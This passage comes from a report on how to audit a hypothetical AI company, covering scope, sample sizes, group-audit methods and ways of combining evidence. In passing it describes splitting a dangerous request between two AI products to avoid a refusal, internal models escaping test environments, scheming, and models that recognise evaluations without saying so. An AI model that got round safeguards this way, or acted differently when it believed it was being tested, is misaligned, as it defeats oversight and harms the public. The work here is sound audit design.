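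Parts that are safe alone can also be unsafe when combined. Marlpit's pharmaceutical version explains laboratory methods in detail but cannot act outside a closed workspace. The public agent can order supplies but refuses dangerous biology questions. The biosecurity firm approves both. Then Marlpit lets customers pass files between the two, and a malicious scientist can turn a method from the pharmaceutical version into a shopping list for the public agent. The public agent receives only a list of ordinary chemicals and equipment, which does not trigger a refusal.

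The last error is to assume that a company with good product security also has good internal security. Marlpit's information security firm might attack the public service for a month and never get in, while 200 researchers share one password to the computers that hold the internal model. A thief who wants that model doesn't need to go through the public service. Internal weaknesses have already caused harm. Charnock and colleagues cite three incidents that Anthropic disclosed, in which internal models undergoing cybersecurity tests got onto the internet through misconfigured test environments and gained access to other organisations' live systems.

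This argument counts strongly against drawing company-wide conclusions from narrow audits, but less strongly against doing narrow audits at all. An audit of the public agent avoids portfolio blindness if it draws conclusions only about that agent and not about internal security. Configuration drift is harder to avoid because it can invalidate even a modest conclusion about one product.

### Three lenses on one company

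To support a conclusion about the whole company, the lead has to combine the team's findings from three areas. The first covers what the models and systems can do and whether their safeguards work. The second covers computing hardware (chips and data centres), who can access it, and what has been running on it. The third covers governance, meaning who makes decisions, what information they use, and what happens when someone objects.

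Gomez and colleagues divide the subject differently, counting secure computing as part of the system level. Hardware is still worth examining separately, because the model evaluators can test only the models they know about. Their list of models comes from Marlpit, but records of computing can come from someone else.

Suppose Marlpit rents its chips, and the cloud provider's invoices for the year total 10 million chip-hours. Training and running the three known systems took 8.2 million. The other 1.8 million might have gone to failed experiments or to a fourth model that nobody mentioned. Governance reviewers can look for whoever approved the spending. If they find budget papers for abandoned training runs that used 1.5 million chip-hours, the audit lead can ask Marlpit's engineers about the remaining 300,000 and the specific months in which they were used.

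None of the three groups of specialists would get this far alone. The security firm that reads the invoices has no reason to know how much computing a training run needs, and the evaluators who do know would not normally ask for invoices. So the lead needs to keep one inventory of systems, machines and decisions that every specialist can correct. (If Marlpit owned its chips, the usage records would be its own, and the check would be weaker.)

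### Is the whole company too much to audit?

Critics can fairly object that a company-wide audit is expensive, that "the whole company" is a vague scope, and that too few people can do the work. There is good evidence for the shortage. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier AI developers, reports that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators may have to take staff off research and pre-release testing to work inside developers. In the first such assessment, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents.

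An audit of a whole company need not be vague, because the entity and the risks are separate choices. Nobody can audit whether Marlpit is "safe", but an audit can cover the whole company for two risks and ignore the rest. METR, for example, assessed four companies for the risk from misaligned agents alone.

Cost and limited capacity will keep many audits narrow for some time. A narrow audit is still useful if the report states what the auditors assume about everything they did not examine. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) similarly argues that regulation based on AI evaluations should require developers to identify and justify the main assumptions behind the tests. These include the assumptions that the testers drew out the model's full abilities and that the test tasks are a fair stand-in for the real danger.

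A report on Marlpit's public agent might state these assumptions:

- no subscriber can reach the pharmaceutical version;
- the filter settings in use are the ones that the evaluators tested;
- nobody outside Marlpit has a copy of the weights.

If the auditors list their assumptions, a state attorney general could ask Marlpit for evidence on each, and the next auditor would know where to start. But a conclusion must not depend on an assumption alone. If the auditors assume that the filters work and conclude that subscribers cannot get dangerous answers, they have found out almost nothing.

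The list of assumptions will also be incomplete, because auditors cannot include one about a route to harm they have not thought of. Barnett and Thiergart count comprehensive threat modelling (working out all the ways things could go wrong) among the assumptions that evaluations depend on.

### Starting from the developer's claims

Auditors can keep a scope specific by building it from the developer's safety claims and trying to verify or falsify each one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this design for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The principles, which Apollo calls a "minimal starting point", cover only the loss of control that could come from scheming, where a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend.

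An obvious worry is that a developer will claim only what it can easily defend. Apollo's answer, in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), is a list of four claims that any developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity to do so.
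3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

A company that will not make one of these claims has told the auditors something worth reporting.

The claims need different kinds of evidence. A single transcript could falsify the third claim, but the auditors would need to know about all internal use to verify it. They can test the fourth more directly, by planting transcripts that contain subversive reasoning and counting how many the company's monitors flag. The results also matter for the third claim, because if the monitors miss most of the planted cases, a year of logs without an alarm is poor evidence that nothing happened. A lead therefore has good reason to have someone test the monitors early.

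Apollo now has a chance to try this out. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months on questions that match the four claims. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms under which Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three areas. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

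METR has a more open-ended task at the same company. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches as it learns more.

Open-ended work can find risks that nobody made a claim about, or that a claim alone may not reveal. The environment variable at Anthropic is an example. A claim that monitors cover all internal agents would have sent an auditor to the right system, but METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so finding it required freedom to explore. Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to range more widely so that evaluators can find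 more "unknown unknowns".

It is hard to know when an open-ended search is finished, and a search that finds nothing gives the reader little to rely on. An assurance conclusion needs criteria, and a claim can supply them if it is specific enough. It seems best to spend most of the effort on testing claims and keep a fixed share for open-ended search. If eight people work at Marlpit for six months, the lead could leave one of them without an assigned claim, which would use 26 of the 208 person-weeks. Anything this person finds can become a new claim for the others to test.

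### A scoping procedure

The lead first lists the claims in Marlpit's framework, its public statement, and its contract with the pharmaceutical company. The lead should add any claim that readers would assume even though Marlpit never made it. Gomez and colleagues set out a similar order for internal audits, in which auditors identify the risks and list everything they could audit before they write a plan.

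Next, the lead traces each claim to the systems and controls that must work for the claim to be true. The lead assigns each of these to a specialist and writes down any that nobody covers. A first version for Marlpit might look like this.

| Claim | What it depends on | Who examines it | What nobody covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers cannot get help with biological weapons | Public agent, biology filter, the software that decides which version an account receives | Model evaluation and biosecurity firms | The account software |
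| Only approved scientists use the pharmaceutical version | Marlpit's customer checks, the customer's own staff accounts | Lead firm's governance reviewers | The customer's staff accounts |
| No outsider can copy the weights of any model | Staff accounts, research computers, the cloud provider's buildings | Information security firm | The cloud provider's buildings |
| Every public launch had the committee's approval | Release software, committee minutes | Lead firm's governance reviewers | None found |
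| The internal model does not act against its users' instructions (Marlpit has never claimed this) | Internal model, monitoring of its work | Model evaluation firm | Work on researchers' own laptops, where there is no monitoring |

The last column is the most useful, though a lead that is proud of its team may want to leave it out. Marlpit's lead can deal with each gap by finding someone to examine it, narrowing the claim, or stating an assumption in the report. The account software is too important to cover with an assumption, as the earlier example of a billing fault showed, but the model evaluation firm can probably examine it in a week or two. A stated assumption may be the best the lead can do for the cloud provider's buildings.

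Adding more firms does not necessarily fill the gaps. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, as assessors. According to the descriptions Mowshowitz quotes, this phase concentrates on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. That is a sensible place to begin, but the four assessors have closely related tasks, and none of those descriptions mentions biological misuse or theft of model weights. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people have signed, asks developers to embed several organisations across a range of priority risks. A table like Marlpit's would show whether a group of assessors meets that request.

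Before the work begins, the lead should also agree with Marlpit on a rule for widening the scope. Otherwise the lead will have to negotiate each new question when Marlpit has the most reason to resist. The scope could widen if a specialist finds that a claim depends on something missing from the table, if evidence contradicts a stated assumption, or if there is a serious incident. Charnock and colleagues likewise recommend a targeted investigation after a serious incident or a material change.

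The rule also needs a budget. Marlpit's lead could hold back 20 person-weeks. With another 26 set aside for free inquiry, that leaves 162 for the listed claims. The lead would decide alone how to spend the 20 and would ask Marlpit's board for any more. Suppose the security firm discovers in the ninth week that customer support staff can switch any account to the pharmaceutical version. The first claim in the table depends on those staff, but they are not in the table. The lead adds them and spends four of the reserved person-weeks finding out who has used the switch and for which accounts.

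Narrowing the scope should be harder than widening it. ISAE 3000 allows a practitioner to agree to a change in the terms only with reasonable justification, and the practitioner may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. If Marlpit asked in week ten to drop the pharmaceutical version from the audit, the lead would need a better reason to agree than the discovery about support staff, and could not ignore that discovery even if it agreed.

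## How much must be examined to reach a target level

Once the lead and Marlpit have agreed on a scope, the auditors must decide how much of it to examine. Breadth of coverage is how many of the claims, systems and months in the scope they examine at all. Depth is how thoroughly they examine each one. For example, they could cover all four versions of Marlpit's public agent shallowly by asking each one ten dangerous biology questions, or examine only the December version in depth by attacking it for six weeks.

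A thorough examination includes asking the same question more than once, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may answer a request they refused a minute earlier. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by running each prompt 20 times with different random settings and treating the majority result as correct. A single run agreed with the majority for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs did so for 95%. The paper recommends at least three runs per prompt, and more for high-stakes decisions.

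Judging a prompt by the result of most of its runs is a lenient standard for biological weapons. If a prompt gets past Marlpit's filter one time in 20, most runs end in a refusal, but a subscriber who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

### A coverage table for Marlpit

A table with claims as rows and kinds of evidence as columns shows both breadth and depth. The lead should write amounts in the cells, because a tick would look the same for one interview as for thirty. Halfway through the audit, Marlpit's table might look like this.

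| Claim | Governance review | Technical evaluation | Post-deployment monitoring | Conclusion so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers cannot get help with biological weapons | All filter changes, six interviews | 299 cases on the December version | Two weeks of flagged conversations | The December version rarely fails on requests like those tested |
| Only approved scientists use the pharmaceutical version | All customer approvals | Nothing | A year of login records | Only approved accounts logged in |
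| No outsider can copy the weights of any model | Access policy, three interviews | Two attempted thefts in October | Nothing | Two particular attacks failed in October |
| Every public launch had the committee's approval | Papers for all four launches | Nothing | A year of release records | The claim is true |
| The internal model does not act against its users' instructions | Two interviews | 40 test tasks | Nothing | None |

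The thin cell in the top row limits the conclusion to one version of the agent, although the audit is supposed to cover four versions over a year. If Marlpit kept copies of the older versions, the evaluators can test them too. Otherwise, the lead has to say it doesn't know how those versions behaved.

More testing cannot fill the empty cell in the weights row. Two failed attacks in October give no evidence of whether somebody copied the weights in March. To determine that, the security firm needs records of what left Marlpit's network. If Marlpit has deleted them, the lead cannot reach a conclusion about past thefts.

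The empty cell in the launch row hardly matters, because the reviewers have read the papers for every launch. A percentage is therefore a poor summary of the table. Eleven of its 15 evidence cells contain some evidence, but "73% coverage" would hide that the lead has almost nothing on the internal model.

### How many cases are enough if none fails

Suppose the public agent gives a dangerous answer to a share p of dangerous requests. It handles one randomly chosen request safely with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluators want an agent that bad to have little chance of a clean result. If C is the confidence they want, the chance must be no more than 1 − C:

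(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

They then take logarithms and divide both sides by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the evaluators need 299 cases.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases for 95% confidence | Clean cases for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
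| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figures for 95% confidence. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more cases, but ruling out a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

Evaluators can also use the formula in reverse to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that handles all of them safely could still fail on up to 0.57% of such requests, about one in 174, at 95% confidence. Kaur recommends that labs report this limit instead of saying only that they saw no harmful outputs, which would require no extra testing.

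The failure rate that the auditors need to rule out depends on how often people will make dangerous requests. If Marlpit's subscribers make 50,000 dangerous biology requests a year, a failure rate of 1% means 500 dangerous answers and a rate of 0.1% means 50. To keep the expected number below one, the auditors would have to rule out a rate of one in 50,000, which takes about 150,000 test cases without a failure. Reading the answers at two minutes each would take 125 of the audit's 208 person-weeks.

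A test of 299 cases is enough only if the agent fails none of them. The evaluators could plan from the start to tolerate one failure, but they would then need 473 cases. They should not wait until they see a failure in the first 299 cases to decide to extend the test, because that would give a bad agent a second chance to pass.

The same formula works for governance records when there are many of them, but it overstates the sample needed from a small set. Suppose engineers changed the filter settings 40 times last year, and the reviewers want 95% confidence of catching at least one bad change if 5% were bad. The formula gives a sample of 59 changes, which is more than there were. The exact calculation for two bad changes among 40 gives 31, so the reviewers may as well read all 40.

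An audit must also examine enough cases to persuade people who had doubts beforehand. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and who regards releasing the worse model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs 915 cases without a failure before a release makes sense. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the regulator would need 9,204.

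### When the formula misleads

These numbers apply only to requests like the ones in the sample. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public benchmark with 9,089 real chatbot queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks could still be useful, because Marlpit is worried about attackers rather than ordinary users. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can say how closely the benchmarks resemble them.

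If the evaluators ask Marlpit's agent 299 questions in English, they learn little about how it handles questions in Korean or a question hidden in an attached file. If they identify six such routes and want the same assurance about each, they need 299 cases per route, or 1,794 in all.

Prompts in a benchmark are often variations on a few templates, so they are not independent either. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are. If 300 prompts come from 12 templates of 25 and ρ is 0.1, they are worth only about 88 independent ones, and a clean result rules out a failure rate of about 3%, not 1%. (The correction is approximate.)

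The formula also fails when attackers learn from each attempt. When a biosecurity expert sends Marlpit's agent 100 messages, basing each on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial needs a different person, or at least a fresh start that uses nothing from the first.

A skilled campaign can still be far more informative than a list of prompts. If a campaign would break a badly protected agent 90% of the time, two independent campaigns would both fail against it only 1% of the time. To establish the 90% figure, the evaluators must first run the campaign against an agent they know is weak, such as a copy of Marlpit's with most of its filter removed. According to Kaur, labs routinely build weakened models like this but almost never report how often their testers broke them.

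The evaluators also need to know how often the campaign would break an acceptable agent. If it would do so 10% of the time, a campaign that fails to break the agent multiplies the odds that the agent is acceptable by 9. If it would do so 85% of the time, because the experts break nearly everything, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

Models that recognise a test also undermine the formula. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI judge concluded that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that the report barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

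Testers can't rely on a model to disclose that it has recognised an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which an older model, Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

If the evaluators at Marlpit had to throw out 43% of their 299 cases, about 170 would remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 1.7%. Even this is optimistic, because the cases in which the model noticed nothing may be the easier ones, and the evaluators would need access to the model's internals to know which cases to throw out.

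Some failures are too rare to assess by sampling. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the practical maximum. Suppose a model has either a certain failure rate or half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, 100,000 trials without a failure will not even double the odds that the model has the lower one. Nobody knows whether dangerous biology answers are that rare. If they are, Marlpit's auditors should stop adding prompts and look for other evidence, perhaps by reading the filter's code or checking whether the model has the dangerous knowledge.

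### Confidence across several conclusions

Suppose the evaluators reach a separate conclusion about each of the four versions of Marlpit's public agent, each with 95% confidence. If errors in the four conclusions are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.95^4, or about 81%. To be 95% confident that all four are right, the evaluators need about 98.7% confidence in each, which is the fourth root of 0.95.

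Independence is a strong assumption here, because the same people would test all four versions with the same questions. If that makes errors in the four conclusions coincide, the probability that all four are correct is higher than 81%. In the worst case the errors never coincide, and the four 5% chances of error add up to a 20% chance that at least one conclusion is wrong. Without assuming independence, the lead can therefore claim only 80% confidence in all four conclusions together. To claim 95%, it needs 98.75% confidence in each.

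This protection adds only two cases per version. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, the evaluators need 437 clean cases per version without assuming independence and 435 if they assume it, both well above the original 299. Testing four versions without assuming independence takes 1,748 cases, compared with 1,196 at 95% confidence for each version.

All of this assumes that confidence matches the actual success rate, so that auditors are right in 95 of every 100 conclusions they hold with 95% confidence. The sampling formula does not guarantee this, because it limits only how often a bad agent gets a clean result, like the 5% target in the earlier audit risk example. If a governance reviewer reads some minutes and feels 95% sure, that figure is a judgement, and nobody has checked how often such judgements are right. If they are right 85% of the time, four independent conclusions will all be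 right only 52% of the time.

### How accountants divide materiality across a group

Accountants have the same problem when they audit a group of companies. The Journal of Accountancy's *Component Materiality for Group Audits* (2008) gives the example of five subsidiaries, each with a 5% chance of containing a material error that the auditors missed. The chance that at least one subsidiary contains such an error is about 23%.

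In financial auditing, AUASB's *ASA 600 Special Considerations* (2022), the Australian edition of the international standard on group audits, requires the lead auditor to treat smaller errors as material in each component than in the group as a whole. This lower threshold requires more testing. It is meant to reduce aggregation risk, the chance that undetected or uncorrected errors add up to more than the group's threshold. The lead auditor sets the thresholds using professional judgement, and the components' thresholds may add up to more than the group's.

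In the Journal of Accountancy article's example, the threshold for the group is $5 million. Giving each of the five subsidiaries a threshold of $1 million would be safe but wasteful, since undetected errors could total $5 million only if all five subsidiaries had the largest possible one at once. Giving each nearly $5 million leads to the 23% risk. The article's middle figure depends on how many subsidiaries could plausibly contain a missed error at the same time. With a 5% risk at each, the chance that more than two do is 0.12%, well within the article's 2% limit for the group. The auditors can therefore plan for two errors and give each subsidiary a threshold of $2.5 million, half the group's threshold.

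This method assumes that errors are independent, and it does not account for small errors that add up across many subsidiaries. Good group-level controls reduce both dangers, according to the article.

Stewart and Kinney (2013), in *Group Audits, Group-Level Controls, and Component Materiality*, include such controls in the calculation. They argue that the methods auditors use vary widely, lack theoretical support, and may either miss the target or cost too much. Their model extends the audit risk model from one component to many. It is Bayesian, so the lead starts with what it already knows about the group's structure, controls and circumstances, and updates this with evidence from each component. Some components may also have fixed constraints, for instance because the law requires a separate audit of a subsidiary.

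From these inputs, the model calculates component thresholds that meet the lead's overall target efficiently. In the numerical results, an efficient audit depends heavily on group-level controls and well-organised subgroups of components. If the lead has good reason to trust a control that operates across all components, it can presumably do less work on each one.

Since December 2023, group auditors have had to consider the risk of every component instead of selecting the significant ones by default, as ICAEW's *Auditing groups a risk based approach to component scoping* explains. They often cannot visit every component, so *Managing group audit risk in a multicomponent audit setting* distinguishes between the risk from unaudited components and the ordinary sampling risk within audited ones, and offers a method for finding the minimum number to audit.

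Under the Australian standard, auditors can test centrally when the group keeps its records in one place and its activities and controls are much the same everywhere. They may then treat several components as one population. Separate lines of business and decentralised controls favour local work.

Marlpit's lead could use the same reasoning for the biology filter. If all four versions of the agent send their answers through one filter with the same settings, the evaluators can test the filter once, with 299 cases instead of 1,748. The standard suggests asking whether a control was designed centrally and whether an automated control has the same configuration everywhere. But this works only for the filter. Each version uses a different model, and a newer model may phrase a dangerous answer in a way the filter doesn't recognise.

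### What does not carry over to AI

Component materiality works because monetary errors can be added together. An error of $2 million and another of $3 million total $5 million, whichever subsidiaries they are in. An overstatement in one subsidiary can also cancel an understatement in another.

The harms that concern Marlpit's auditors can't be added up or offset in this way. A filter that refuses too many schoolchildren's questions doesn't offset the theft of a model. A single dangerous answer might be as bad as a hundred if the person who receives it is capable enough. Two findings that look trivial separately can be serious together, as in the earlier example of the shopping list. The lead has no company-wide total from which to work out how much biological risk each system can be allowed.

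Accountants also set a "clearly trivial" amount, below which specialists need not report an error to the lead. Marlpit's lead should be very reluctant to set one, at least for anything that involves biology or the weights. The security firm might consider it trivial that support staff can switch accounts to the pharmaceutical version, because no weights are at risk, but the biosecurity firm would disagree.

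Losses from some ordinary harms can be added together. If the public agent sometimes orders the wrong goods, the losses are in dollars, so the lead could set a limit for the year and divide it among the four versions, much as accountants do. For severe harms, the lead can still follow accountants in calculating joint confidence, attending to shared controls and sending people where the risk is, but it has to set the threshold for each system by judgement.

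### How much time and access evaluators get

Evaluators rarely have enough time for the larger samples. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed public reports from AI companies and evaluators and found no company that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. Companies may have given evaluators more time without reporting it publicly.

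With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually try basic prompts and existing benchmarks. They seldom have time to design new tests, build the software needed to test a model's full abilities, or repeat tests that went wrong. They are therefore likely to find only the obvious problems.

Shortening an audit reduces its coverage more than proportionally, because much of the work comes before the first usable result. Suppose two evaluators at Marlpit need eight person-days to build and check their biology test, after which each can run and grade 100 cases a day. In one week, they have two person-days left for testing, enough for 200 cases. If they find no failures, they can rule out a failure rate above about 1.5%. Quadrupling the time to 20 business days leaves 32 person-days for testing, enough for 3,200 cases, or 16 times as many, and the same result would rule out a failure rate above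 about 0.1%.

The depth of access matters too. Most outside evaluators get black-box access, meaning they can send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word, or train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them see all of the model's internal workings. As of January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model.

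Grey-box access can partly make up for a short testing period. An evaluator who sees the model's output probabilities needs far fewer samples to estimate how likely it is to start a dangerous answer. But extra samples do little to expose a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Deeper access also takes time to use, so evaluators can do little with it in three days.

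The study proposes three access levels. The most basic combines black-box access with at least 20 business days, so a one-week evaluation doesn't meet it. When Charnock and colleagues published their paper on embedded assessments in September, most outside evaluators were still testing checkpoints remotely. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident faced the limits described earlier and also could not look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

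These conditions affect whole columns of Marlpit's coverage table. A remote connection to a model lets the evaluators add to the technical column, but the monitoring and governance cells stay empty unless Marlpit also provides logs and people to interview. One week is too short for the 1,748 cases in the example above, so the evaluators would have to choose between testing one version reasonably well and four versions badly.

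A longer window may delay the launch. It also increases the risk of configuration drift, since developers often keep changing a model in the weeks before release. Marlpit could freeze the model for the whole period, or the evaluators could reserve 299 of their 3,200 cases to run on the final version. Reserving them would leave 2,901 for the main test, slightly too few to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

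## How governance, technical and monitoring evidence are combined

Marlpit's auditors have three pieces of evidence about the claim that subscribers cannot get help with biological weapons: the governance reviewers' study of every filter change, 299 clean test cases on the December version of the public agent, and two weeks of conversations that Marlpit's monitoring software flagged as suspicious. Each specialist can report accurately on one of these, but the report's users want a single conclusion, so the lead has to decide how much each finding adds to the others.

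Accountants mostly combine audit evidence by judgement. The audit risk model covers one assertion at a time and, according to *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence*, has no proper way to aggregate evidence across a company's accounts.

### What the auditors can learn from each kind

| Evidence | What the auditors can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Governance review | Who approved each filter change, when, and whether anyone objected | Whether the filter stops dangerous answers |
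| Technical evaluation | How often the December version answers requests like those in the test | How earlier versions behaved, or what attackers will think of |
| Post-deployment monitoring | What some real subscribers asked for and received | Anything the software failed to flag |

Monitoring has an advantage over the other evidence because it concerns real use, but two weeks with no recorded incidents are hard to interpret. The filter may work, nobody may have used the agent with bad intentions in that time, or somebody may have done so without the software detecting it.

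A genuine log can still be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes a company that took digital fingerprints of 3,413 public web addresses to detect changes. It excluded 82 of them because it might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of those cases, reading stopped exactly at the instrument's size limit. A signature on such a record would prove that nobody had tampered with it, but not that it covered the whole page.

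The paper's remedy is to attach three facts to every important record: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excluded and why. For Marlpit's flagged conversations, the note might read "complete; all subscriber accounts, 1 to 14 December; attached files excluded because the software cannot read them". The exclusion matters a great deal because the evaluators typed all 299 of their questions, so neither group has looked at dangerous questions hidden in attached files.

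### Corroboration, gaps and contradictions

One piece of evidence corroborates another if it bears on the same question and was obtained in a different way. The evaluators saw the agent refuse to answer their questions, and in the flagged conversations it also refused real subscribers, so the two findings support each other.

One kind of evidence can fill a gap in another. If the change records show that the filter's settings stayed the same all year, the lead can extend the December result to earlier months for the filter, but not for the models behind it.

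Evidence can also undermine what the auditors already have. It might contradict the claim, as a conversation would if a subscriber received a working method for growing a virus, or it might show that another finding no longer supports the claim. Suppose the auditors learn from the login records that Marlpit had put the evaluators' accounts on a list of trusted testers with a stricter filter. The claim might still be true, but the 299 clean cases would no longer be evidence about ordinary accounts.

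The lead can mistake repetition for corroboration when documents share a source. The release committee's minutes record that the filter passed its tests. If the committee relied on Marlpit's own test report, and the evaluators borrowed their questions from that report, then the minutes and the evaluators' findings both depend on the same set of questions. For each finding, the lead should ask who observed what, and count each observation once.

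### Updating the odds

In Bayesian updating, the lead starts with a prior, which is the probability of a serious gap before it sees the evidence. Each finding then has a likelihood ratio: the chance of that finding if there is a serious gap, divided by the chance of it if there is none. A ratio below 1 makes a gap less likely. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability of a gap divided by the probability of no gap:

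odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The figures in this example are invented. The lead's prior is 20%, so the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The lead then updates these odds on each of the three clean findings in turn, treating the findings as independent.

| Finding | Chance if there is a gap | Chance if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
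| Governance reviewers find no improper change | 45% | 90% | 0.5 | 11.1% |
| Evaluators see no failure | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 3.0% |
| Monitoring reveals no dangerous answer | 36% | 90% | 0.4 | 1.2% |

The final odds are 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.0125, which is a probability of 1.2%.

That figure is too low if monitoring misses the same gaps as the evaluators. A gap that the technical test missed is probably one that typed questions don't reveal, such as one involving the attached files, which the monitoring software can't read either. If monitoring adds nothing, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 3.0%, about two and a half times the lower figure.

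The truth may lie in between. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives a formula for the chance that two reviewers both miss the same fault, where p and q are their separate chances of missing it and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

chance that both miss = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

For Marlpit, p is 0.2 and q is 0.36. With no correlation, both miss 7.2% of serious gaps. With a correlation of 0.25 they both miss 12%, so monitoring misses 60% of the gaps that got past the test, and the final probability is 2.0%. With a correlation of 0.5 the final probability is 2.8%, so monitoring has lost nearly all its value. (These two results assume that false alarms remain independent.)

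Nobody at Marlpit will know the correlation, but the lead can still ask each specialist to list the problems their methods could not detect, and then compare the lists. If attached files appear on two lists, the evaluators should test attached files, which would probably be more useful than a third week of logs.

The result also depends on the prior. A lead that started at 50% would finish at 4.8% with three independent findings, or 11.1% if monitoring added nothing. Reporting a range like this is safer than choosing one prior and defending it.

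One bad finding can outweigh several clean ones. Suppose the flagged conversations include one verified dangerous answer, and such an answer is 50 times as likely if there is a serious gap as if there is not. With the original prior and the other two findings still clean, the probability of a serious gap is 61%. The lead should not average this finding with the clean reports and call the result "mixed".

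### More reviewers with the same blind spot

Hiring more evaluators doesn't remove a blind spot they all share. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* illustrates this with a model from reliability engineering. Suppose 20% of serious gaps are invisible to evaluators who only type questions, and each of these evaluators misses 20% of the remaining gaps. One evaluator then misses 36% of all gaps, two miss 23% and five miss just over 20%, and adding more can't bring the figure below 20%. Two equally good evaluators with unrelated blind spots would miss only 13%.

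The correction for similar test prompts also applies to reviewers. The paper counts a group of n reviewers as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, a group of any size is worth fewer than two independent reviewers.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of AI judges are correlated. Nine language models from seven families each labelled 1,000 short passages, mostly by deciding whether one statement followed from another. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per passage. In the main test, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones.

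A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 passages, whereas independence would predict fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes, which recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

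These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The result is still a warning for auditors who have AI do much of their reading, as METR did after the Hugging Face incident, because three models agreeing that a transcript is harmless is weaker evidence than it seems.

People working independently can also make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who collected 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so two audit firms with no staff or software in common could still miss the same subtle gap.

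### Belief functions

A lead using Bayesian probability must divide all of its probability between "gap" and "no gap". If it knows almost nothing about Marlpit, it might say 50%, the same figure it might give after months of evenly balanced evidence. With belief functions, the lead can distinguish the two cases by assigning some belief to "gap", some to "no gap", and leaving the rest uncommitted to represent what it doesn't know.

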